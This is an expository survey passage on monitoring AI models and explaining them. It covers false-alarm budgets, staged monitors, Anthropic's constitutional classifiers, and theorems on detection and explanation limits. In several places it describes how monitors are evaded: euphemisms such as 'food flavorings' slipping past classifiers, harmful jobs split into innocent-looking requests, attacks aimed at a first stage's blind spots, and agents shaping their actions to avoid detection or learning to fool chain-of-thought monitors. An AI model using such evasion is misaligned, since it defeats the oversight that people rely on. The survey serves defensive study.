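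Other monitors in the same test exceeded their 10% false-alarm budget, with rates of 18.7% and 20%, because the test cases differed from those Gao had used to set the thresholds. The test was small and used a single 7-billion-parameter model. Probes did better at recognising high-stakes requests, where adding one to a simple text-based monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% under a 5% budget.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator concerned with how many tasks are interrupted should therefore set the false-alarm limit per task rather than per check.

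Confirming a very low false-positive rate also requires a lot of data. The strictest simple method is to set the threshold at the highest score seen in a sample of harmless cases. Gao calculates that this sample needs at least 59 independent cases to give 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 cases.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues show in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) that this kind of calibration can work. They set a single threshold from labelled examples, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limit on tests of mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Their guarantee assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor is later used on, an assumption that failed in Gao's test.

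### What computing power buys

One theorem connects how well a monitor detects attacks to how much computation it uses, but it is narrow. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, messages that anyone can open, but only after a certain amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve it, but a much faster filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the harmful prompt from an innocent one.

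The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and it shows only that some specially constructed model has this weakness. It covers only filters that read the prompt, not monitors that check what the model does after solving the puzzle.

The cost of an ordinary monitor depends mostly on how much it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. A monitor that scores each message on its own reads the transcript once, so its cost grows in proportion to the transcript's length. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation so far before every score costs more, and its cost grows with the square of the length. For 50 messages of 200 tokens each, the first monitor reads 10,000 tokens and the second reads 255,000. For 100 messages, they read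 20,000 and about a million. The gap is smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to score every message.

The transcripts contained two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. The other kind was prompt injection. With the open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUCs were:

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition | Prompt injection |
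|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation, rating the overall intent | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation, rating the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Rereading the conversation helped against decomposition attacks, but the wording of the monitor's question made the biggest difference. Every transcript in the injection test contained a malicious instruction, and the harmless transcripts were those in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that rated the overall intent of the conversation couldn't tell the harmful transcripts from the harmless ones. Asking about the agent's latest action instead solved the problem at no extra cost.

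Using a larger monitor helped much more against prompt injection than against decomposition. On decomposition, a 2-billion-parameter model that rated overall intent had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. On prompt injection, when both models rated the latest action and false positives were capped at 10%, the smaller model caught 46% of attacks and the larger one caught 99.8%.

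In tests by Pramod and colleagues, telling the monitor to reason step by step before giving a score was not worth the extra output. On Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output by 38 to 113, and the AUC fell slightly for all four prompts they tried. On Gemma 4, it multiplied the output by 49 to 80, and the AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036.

Sometimes a monitor that uses little compute performs much worse. Schirmer and colleagues tried to detect wrong solutions to maths problems from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which take no extra compute to obtain. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this method caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate verifier model caught more than 90%.

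All of these false-positive rates are far above the 0.01% in the earlier example. Pramod and colleagues set a limit of 10% because it was the lowest that most of their monitors could meet. With a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest possible score. The monitors also raised many false alarms when an agent refused to go along with an attack. On most models, the monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first sign of harm.

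### Running a cheap monitor first

A staged monitor saves computing power by running a more demanding check only on actions that a lighter check has found suspicious. Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing power as the agent and flags 98% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. The second stage uses 25% as much as the agent but runs only on flagged actions. It keeps 97% of the true alarms and 0.5% of the false ones.

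| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 100 | 999,900 |
| First stage flags | 98 | about 20,000 |
| Second stage keeps | 95 | about 100 |

The second stage runs on about 2% of actions, so it adds 0.5% to the cost, compared with 25% if it ran on every action. The whole system adds about 1.5%, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. This is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson limit, because the design just reserves the second stage for cases where it is likely to change the answer. The first stage can raise 20,000 false alarms a day because no person sees them.

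The calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. The 0.5% figure applies to harmless actions that the first stage has already flagged. If both stages react to the same superficial features, such as the word "password", the second might keep 20% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then get about 4,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be correct.

Shared blind spots matter most when an operator adds a monitor as a backup. Suppose a second cheap monitor, also with 98% recall, runs alongside the first, and the system escalates anything that either one flags. Together they miss only 0.04% of harmful actions if their misses are independent, but if they miss the same actions, they still miss 2%, the same as one monitor alone.

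People who misuse a system can also look for whatever the first stage misses. If half of the harmful actions used a trick that the first stage catches only 10% of the time, total recall would fall from 95% to 52%. The cost and the number of false alarms would stay the same, so the operator might not notice. Sending a random 1% of unflagged actions to the second stage as well would partly remedy this. It would add about 0.25% to the cost and, in this example, expose one of the missed actions roughly every two days.

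Adapting to the monitor helps attackers more when they have more freedom. Pramod and colleagues let a model reword recorded attacks for up to five rounds without changing the harmful actions. None of 40 injection attacks and one of 40 decomposition attacks escaped their best monitor at a 10% budget. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent itself is the attacker and designs its actions to avoid detection. There, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten tries at a 1% false-positive rate.

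### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses a staged monitor to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It generates the monitor's training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says an early prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that an improved version increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

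That version checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. Some had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when checked without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive redesigns. The first used a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. The second put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. The final design replaced it with an activation probe.

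A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Gao points out that activations contain no information beyond the text the model has read, so a probe can't outperform an ideal reader of that text. Adding a probe to a real classifier can still improve detection. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

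| System | Cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Staging accounts for only part of the saving. When Cunningham and colleagues added the small classifier, they also moved to a newer, more efficient large classifier, which on its own cut the monitor's computation by a factor of three. Switching to the probe then cut it by a further factor of eight.

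The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop came before the redesigns. The final system also refuses slightly more than the version with the small classifier.

The gain in robustness over that version is uncertain too. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, we would expect 1.7, and the chance of finding at most one would be almost even. No one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across all the test questions, although experts using automated tools did find some for the previous version. These tests substitute for measuring recall on real traffic, where nobody knows how many harmful requests the system missed.

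## What can a monitor not detect at any price?

If a harmful action and a harmless one leave exactly the same record, no monitor can tell them apart, however much computing power it has.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example from a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent made mistakes such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, but sent the same final reply as in a correct run. A language model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model read every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

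### How much the evidence allows

The total variation distance measures how much the records of harmful cases differ from those of harmless ones. Any group of records accounts for some fraction of the harmful cases and some fraction of the harmless cases, and the distance is the largest difference between these two fractions across all groups. It is 0 if every record is equally common in both kinds of case, and 1 if no record occurs in both.

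Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses this distance to limit a monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful cases it flags and the share of harmless cases it passes. Flagging at random gives 50%. The proof is short:

1. Balanced accuracy is ½ × (recall + 1 − false-positive rate), which equals ½ + ½ × (recall − false-positive rate).
2. The records that a monitor flags form a group. Recall is that group's share of the harmful cases, and the false-positive rate is its share of the harmless ones.
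3. By definition, the difference between these shares is at most the distance.

Therefore:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × distance

A monitor reaches this limit by using the Neyman-Pearson rule from the previous section, which flags every record that is more common in harmful cases than in harmless ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomized monitor is a mix of fixed rules, none of which can exceed the limit. Statisticians have long known this result, as Xu acknowledges. The new part is measuring how far real monitors fall short of the limit.

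In Xu's test cases, an assistant serves many customers. A customer asks for a detail from their own file, and the assistant states a value. In a leak, the value comes from another customer's file.

- At distance 0, both customers' values are equally plausible, and a coin flip decides which value belongs to whom. The stated value is no more suspicious in a leak than in a correct answer, so the limit is 50%.
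- At distance 0.5, half of the leaks contain the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type where the customer asked for a delivery address. Flagging those catches 50% of leaks and passes every correct answer, so the limit is 75%.
- At distance 1, every leak contains the wrong kind of value, and a monitor can reach 100%.

The same proof shows that recall can never exceed the false-positive rate plus the distance. A monitor with 95% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate, like the staged one in the previous section, needs a distance of at least 0.9499. At a distance of 0.5, a monitor with the same false-positive rate could have at most 50.01% recall.

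### Properties that need two runs

A single run is enough to show that an agent broke some rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". Other rules, called hyperproperties, are about the relationship between runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. Checking this takes a second run, to show what the other users would have seen without those commands. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also includes requirements about knowledge and robustness.

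For an assistant with many customers, noninterference means that one customer's data must not influence another's answers. Sycophancy, like noninterference, depends on how the assistant would have answered a different input. If an assistant agrees with a user who happens to be right, the conversation doesn't show whether it would also have agreed with the opposite claim. In Xu's tests on such cases, monitors that read only one conversation had a balanced accuracy of 49.6%.

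A single run can still be useful. A blood type in the address field could be a typing error in the customer's own file, so it does not prove a leak, but it is strong evidence of one. The logical argument rules out certainty from a single run, but a monitor can still do better than chance unless the distance is 0.

An operator can get the missing evidence by repeating the request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes too, and nothing else could have changed it, the data influenced it. Xu tested language models with and without this second run, using leaks at distance 0:

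| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine the second run) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the model imagined the second run instead of observing it, its value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. It usually repeated the value it had just read. Monitors with a single run still did no better than chance when Xu extended the conversations from 2 turns to 64 without adding relevant evidence.

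Repeating a request works only if the operator can control the other customer's data, and a system that recognises the test could behave differently during it. The method's results also varied more across models for sycophancy, where balanced accuracy with two runs and a rule ranged from 50% to 100%.

### The part of the shortfall that is avoidable

At distance 1, where perfect detection is possible, the nine language models in Xu's test averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether each value was on the list for its field scored 100%.

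Xu narrowed this gap by adding a rule that told the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across seven of the models, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the shortfall. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so current models may well do better at distance 1. At distance 0, the same rule left the seven models at chance, which the proof shows is the best any model can do.

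Missing background knowledge can also cause part of a shortfall. In a control test, every leak contained one particular value from the field's normal list, and correct answers never did. The distance was still 1, but the language models had no information about which value to look for, and they averaged 49.8%. An operator who knows the value can give it to the monitor.

Even setting up a distance of 0 takes care. In an earlier version of Xu's test, two language models had checked all 40 scenarios and judged each one impossible to decide from a single run. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, which gave the monitors a clue. Using coin flips to remove this clue overturned three of the study's findings.

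Other tests show monitors failing to use evidence they have. When Mohammadi's model read every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model missed 12 of 27 safety violations that exact checks on the agent's tool calls had caught. When given the full audit logs, it still missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms.

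Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the two kinds of failure for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They prove that this reasoning can raise the best possible accuracy, compared with reading the prompt alone, by at most

√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the behaviour of interest, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If I is 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms), the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points. Real monitors may gain less, because they misread the reasoning or misjudge which outputs are harmful.

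However, developers can change I itself. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, rewarding a model for reasoning that was more informative about its answers helped stop it from learning to fool the monitor.

### Comparing runs narrowly or broadly

Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so a monitor that compares two runs needs a rule for which differences matter. A narrow comparison covers only the value the customer asked for. Xu found that this works well when the leak is in that value. With four possible values, two runs match by chance a quarter of the time, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 87.5%, and the monitors scored 88.4%. With four runs, they scored 99.3%.

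But a leak can also appear elsewhere in the answer, such as in a passing detail. The narrow comparison missed 98.6% of these leaks. A broad comparison, which counted any difference, caught 90.4% of them but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

Xu derives this trade-off from a simple model. An answer has several parts, any of which might contain the leak, and each part may also change harmlessly between runs. The monitor raises an alarm if any part it compares has changed. Its balanced accuracy is then:

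½ + ½ × (chance that the leak is in a compared part) × (chance that no compared part changes harmlessly)

Suppose an answer has ten parts that are equally likely to contain the leak, and each has a 20% chance of changing harmlessly. Comparing one part gives 54% accuracy, comparing four gives 58%, and comparing all ten gives 55%, none of which is much better than guessing. If each part had only a 1% chance of changing harmlessly, comparing all ten would give 95%.

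The conflict therefore depends on how much answers vary for harmless reasons. An operator can reduce that variation by comparing meaning instead of wording or by requiring a fixed format. Xu describes the dilemma as forced, but the proof assumes that parts change independently and that the monitor treats any change in a compared part as a leak. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally, and it caught 40% of the leaks outside the requested value with 6% false alarms.

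An operator can also repeat each request many times and compare how often each answer appears. The number of runs needed grows as 1 ÷ (distance)², where distance now measures how much the answer frequencies differ between the two versions of the other customer's data. For a yes-or-no answer, detecting a distance of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, and detecting 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. Answers with more possible values need more runs.

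### Missing evidence and a deadline

Evidence can also exist but fail to reach the monitor. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that collect reports from several machines while an attacker can delay or block reports but cannot forge them. They prove that no such monitor can have all three of these properties:

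- Sound: it never gives a confident all-clear when a violation has happened, and never reports a violation when none has.
- Decisive: it never answers "unknown".
- Available: it answers by every deadline.

The theorem covers violations that later events cannot undo and that can be established only with evidence from at least two machines. An example is two robots entering a certain area during the same hour when a rule forbids it.

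1. In one run, both robots enter, but the attacker blocks the second robot's report.
2. In another run, only the first robot enters, so the second has nothing to report.
3. At the deadline, the monitor has the same single report in both runs, so it must give the same answer.
4. "No violation" is wrong in the first run, and "violation" is wrong in the second.

The proof of the CAP theorem uses the same kind of argument, although Kekatos and colleagues note that their result does not follow from CAP.

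Dropping any one of the three properties removes the contradiction. Without a deadline, the monitor can wait for the second report, but if the attacker blocks that report forever, the monitor never answers. A monitor that guesses gives up soundness. Guessing may be acceptable if reports go missing only rarely and by accident, but an attacker can choose to block the report that matters.

The remaining option is to allow a third answer, "unknown", which is useful only if the monitor can detect when evidence is missing. In the design by Kekatos and colleagues, each machine numbers its reports and regularly sends a short message with the latest number. A gap in the numbers reveals a lost report, and a missing message reveals a silent machine. The monitor gives an all-clear only for the period in which it can confirm that it has received every report.

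They tested this on a simulated swarm of four robots with nine violations. Separate checks on each robot gave false all-clears for all nine, because no robot broke the rules by itself. A central monitor that ignored missing reports gave three false all-clears, and the new design gave none. In another test, which included blocked reports, the new design returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks. Removing the short messages reduced the data sent by less than 7% but led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks.

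A monitor that always answers "unknown" is sound and available but useless, so Kekatos and colleagues also require the monitor to give the correct answer within a limited time whenever no report is missing. Someone still has to decide what the system does after an "unknown". If it stops each time, anyone who can block reports can shut it down, but if it continues, violations can get through.

Language models seldom give this third answer on their own. When Xu offered them a "cannot verify" option on cases that nobody could decide, they chose it 12.6% of the time. One small Llama model approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean answers.

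### Judging each step or the finished record

A monitor that must stop an agent before it does harm cannot wait for the full record, and two studies suggest that this makes it less accurate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in 237 written solutions to physics problems. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 61.4% when they judged one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and 63.7% when they judged the finished solution. Judging step by step, they missed 42% of the faulty solutions instead of 38%, and identified the exact faulty step in 20% instead of 26%.

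Yeadon and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because in the step-by-step test a false alarm at any step counted against the whole solution. The weakest model on this measure flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference when it tested monitors on records of AI agents making risky mistakes without any attack. One test cut each risky record off just after the first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.5% of the full risky records but only 40% of the shortened ones. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 24% to 6.5%, so part of the change was a greater tendency to answer "safe". Even so, its balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to 67%. GPT-5.5's fell from about 73% to 66%.

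An ideal monitor can never do worse with the finished record than with a shortened one, because it could ignore the later steps. But these results don't show how much of the drop is unavoidable. The shortened records still contained the risky action and lacked only what came after it, so a better monitor might avoid some of the drop. Waiting for the full record may improve the verdict, but it cannot stop a payment that the agent has already sent.

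## Can an explanation of a model be faithful, complete and simple?

Someone who understood how a model works could predict harmful behaviour instead of waiting for a monitor to catch it. Ideally the explanation would be faithful (it describes what the model really computes), complete (it leaves out nothing that affects the behaviour) and simple enough for a person to follow. For some models, no perfectly faithful and complete explanation is also simple. The proofs of this show much less about explanations that are nearly right, or that cover only part of what a model does.

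### From a difficulty to a theorem

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judged explanations by their interpretability, meaning whether a person can understand them, and their completeness, meaning how accurately they describe the system. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Completeness in this sense includes faithfulness, so the conflict they described is between two properties instead of three.

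Gilpin and colleagues pointed out that a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network always exists, because one can list every parameter and operation. For ResNet, an image classifier, the list would contain about 50 million parameters and the about ten billion arithmetic operations needed to classify one image, which is more than anyone could follow. But they called it difficult, not impossible, for an explanation to be both complete and readable. They recommended judging explanation methods along the whole curve from the most readable explanation to the most complete one.

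Separating faithfulness from completeness gives the triangle, and an explanation can have any two of the three properties. A list of the model's parameters is faithful and complete, but not simple. For a loan model, "This model ignores the applicant's age" may be faithful and simple, but it is incomplete. "It approves everyone who can repay" is simple and covers every case, but it is false of any real model.

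### The description-length argument

The plainest proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings of a million random bits have no description much shorter than the string itself. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this measure to AI models. The core of the argument is short:

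1. Suppose an explanation is precise enough to work out the model's output for every input.
2. A program can store the explanation and follow it to compute those outputs.
3. This program is as long as the explanation, plus a fixed amount for the part that reads it.
4. By definition, no program that computes the model's outputs is shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity. So the explanation can't be much shorter than that either.

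This is correct, and it applies to formulas, diagrams and English text. But it doesn't show how long the explanation of any particular model has to be. A network with a billion weights might only check whether its input contains an even number of 1s, and that one clause would explain it completely. The size of the network only sets an upper limit on the length of the explanation. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody knows the lower limit for a given language model.

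The argument also applies to a particular model rather than the task it performs. Rao proves that a model with a short program has an equally short perfect explanation. If a short list of rules sorts loan applications as well as a large network, a bank can use the rules and explain them in full.

Length is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. A simple explanation must be short, but a short description can still be hard to understand. For example, a page of code can exactly describe an untrained network whose weights come from a random number generator with a known starting value, but a reader couldn't tell what the network outputs without running the code.

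### Explanations that are slightly wrong

By Rao's theorem, an explanation much shorter than the model's shortest program must be wrong for at least one input, but possibly only one. Suppose a model correctly classifies every 100-digit number as odd or even, except for one arbitrary number. A perfect explanation has to include all 100 digits of that number. An explanation that leaves out the exception needs only one short sentence and is right for every other number.

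Whether the short explanation is good enough depends on what the exception does. If the exception is that a secret phrase makes a language model sabotage its user's code, the explanation leaves out the part that matters most for safety.

Rao tries to prove stronger limits on approximate explanations, with mixed success. One theorem is about a random function of n yes-or-no inputs, which has a table of 2ⁿ answers, one for each combination of inputs. Rao claims that any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the table is almost certainly wrong for at least a quarter of the combinations. However, an explanation could list three quarters of the answers and fill in the rest with whichever answer is more common among them, and it would be wrong for at most an eighth of the combinations. Rao's proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

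Some smooth functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as one can show by counting smooth functions. Another theorem is stated for all smooth functions, but a function that always outputs zero is a counterexample. It is smooth, and "always outputs zero" describes it perfectly however many inputs it has.

Rao also proves that an explanation never becomes harder to find when it has to cover fewer inputs. Suppose a model estimates one house's price at $300,000, and its estimates change by at most $1,000 per square metre. Then "about $300,000" is within $5,000 of the model's estimate for any otherwise identical house whose size differs by up to five square metres. This explanation is simple and nearly exact, but only for a small range of houses.

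Rao concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. But the basic theorem rules out only zero error, which is a stricter requirement than negligible error. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may require something impossible. However, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, which doesn't take a perfect account of every input.

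### The "impossible trinity"

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove a triangle for a popular family of methods. These methods take one input, such as a film review, delete different combinations of its words, and watch how the model's output changes. An input with n features has 2ⁿ versions, because each feature is either present or absent. The three properties are:

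- Interpretable: the explanation belongs to a set of functions that someone has chosen in advance as readable, such as weighted sums.
- Consistent: the method gives the same explanation for every version of the input.
- Efficient: the explanation gives the same output as the model for the version it is supposed to explain. (The word comes from game theory and has nothing to do with speed.)

Suppose a model is not in the readable set. A consistent method gives the same explanation for every version of the input. If that explanation is also efficient for every version, it always gives the same output as the model, so the two are the same function. This is a contradiction, because the explanation is in the readable set and the model is not.

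The proof doesn't depend on the method removing features. It works for any choice of readable set, even one that includes every function except the model itself. It shows only that an unreadable function differs from every readable function on at least one input. The size of the difference matters in practice, and it depends on which functions count as readable.

Zhang and colleagues use an AI system that recommends insulin doses to illustrate the problem. A patient has three positive test results, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units, giving A and B a weight of 1 each and C a weight of 2. The doctor asks what would happen without C and expects 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each.

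Fixed weights of 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C fit both of these answers. But suppose the system also recommends 2 units when only C is positive, and none when all three tests are negative. C would then need a weight of 1 when A and B are positive and 2 when they are negative, so no fixed weights alone can fit all four cases. Weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 can fit them if the explanation also includes a rule that subtracts 1 when all three tests are positive, which makes it slightly longer.

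Zhang and colleagues propose a similar solution, which keeps consistency and replaces efficiency with a weaker property, truthfulness. The explanation may contain terms for single features, pairs and perhaps triples, and it is truthful if it captures everything about the model that such terms can express. It leaves out the effects of larger combinations. Their method, Harmonica, estimates the terms by running the model on random versions of the input and fitting a regression that favours explanations with few terms.

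On film reviews, the version of Harmonica with triples had a truthfulness gap of 0.17, where zero is perfect. The gap for SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature a single weight, was 1.39. On images, the gaps were 0.25 for Harmonica and 2.02 for SHAP. The test favours Harmonica because the scoring includes terms for pairs and triples of features, which SHAP doesn't have. When Harmonica was limited to pairs, its gap on images was 0.66, worse than the 0.43 of a rival method that also uses pairs.

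The extra terms make the explanation less simple. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 16 regions, which allows 16 single terms, 120 pairs and 560 triples. An explanation that used all 696 would be hard to read, but the regression drops many of them.

They also tried giving up a little consistency by using several explanations, each for a different group of versions. With nine explanations per image, the error for versions with at most one region missing was 31.8 times lower than with Integrated Gradients, another standard method. Like the limits on approximate explanations, this result describes a gradual tradeoff, in which reducing the error means having more explanations to read.

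### What feature attributions can hide

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. People often use these numbers to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of getting a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail completely for any method with two properties:

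- Complete: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues call efficiency, and much narrower than completeness in the triangle.
- Linear: if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Suppose a model predicts the chance of loan approval from income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. An applicant earns $50,000.

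| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $40,000 | 52% | 70% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $60,000 | 68% | 50% |

Both models' output rises from 20% at the baseline to 60% for this applicant, so a complete method must attribute 40 points to income in both. But earning more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and the attribution doesn't show which model the bank is using.

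Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because changing the model far from the input can produce that attribution without altering the local behaviour. If a rule uses only the attributions to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, its recall in the worst case cannot exceed its false-positive rate, so it does no better than guessing.

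The proof applies only to families of models flexible enough to include these pairs, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions answer such questions correctly. It also doesn't show that attributions fail for typical trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this separately. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended much on the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, some simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

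None of this requires a more complicated explanation. For very small changes, the model's gradient, which is its slope at that input, gives the exact answer. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by at least 1%, and the output never changes by more than the feature does. Then five evenly spaced test runs are enough to answer this, because a change that large cannot appear and vanish between two of them.

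This takes many runs when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to such changes, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Still, their theorem limits one type of summary, and a user who knows which question to ask can often avoid that limit.

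### A limit with four conditions

The description-length argument leaves open whether a different model could do the same job and be easier to explain. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to rule this out for every model that performs well. They claim that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
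- The explanation is completely faithful, which here includes completeness.

They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the surprisal, in this case 3 bits. If the probability is 1, the surprisal is zero.

Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of the task by the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct output given the input, which is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into that output. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They use an explanation's length as a stand-in for whether people can understand it, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They estimate that a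 person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits.

The main result is an inequality:

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output given the input − small terms

The small terms are a constant and a logarithm of the explanation's length. The proof builds a program that reconstructs the output from the explanation and a code. The explanation gives the probability the model assigns to each output, and a standard coding method uses these probabilities to give each output a code whose length in bits is about its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. By definition, no program that produces the output can be shorter than the output's complexity.

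### How long does the explanation have to be?

The inequality is correct, but it is weaker than the four conditions suggest. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so an output's complexity is at most its length plus a constant. The inequality alone therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than the answer it explains. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a 500-word answer contains about 16,000 bits, and an explanation of that length would take about two minutes to read.

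Often the inequality requires far less. The table leaves out the small terms and compares three kinds of output, each 1,000 bits long:

| Correct output | Complexity | Surprise of the best possible model | Minimum length of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fair coin flips | almost always about 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | almost nothing |
| The same patternless string every time | about 1,000 bits | 0 | about 1,000 bits |
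| The first 1,000 binary digits of pi | low | 0 | almost nothing |

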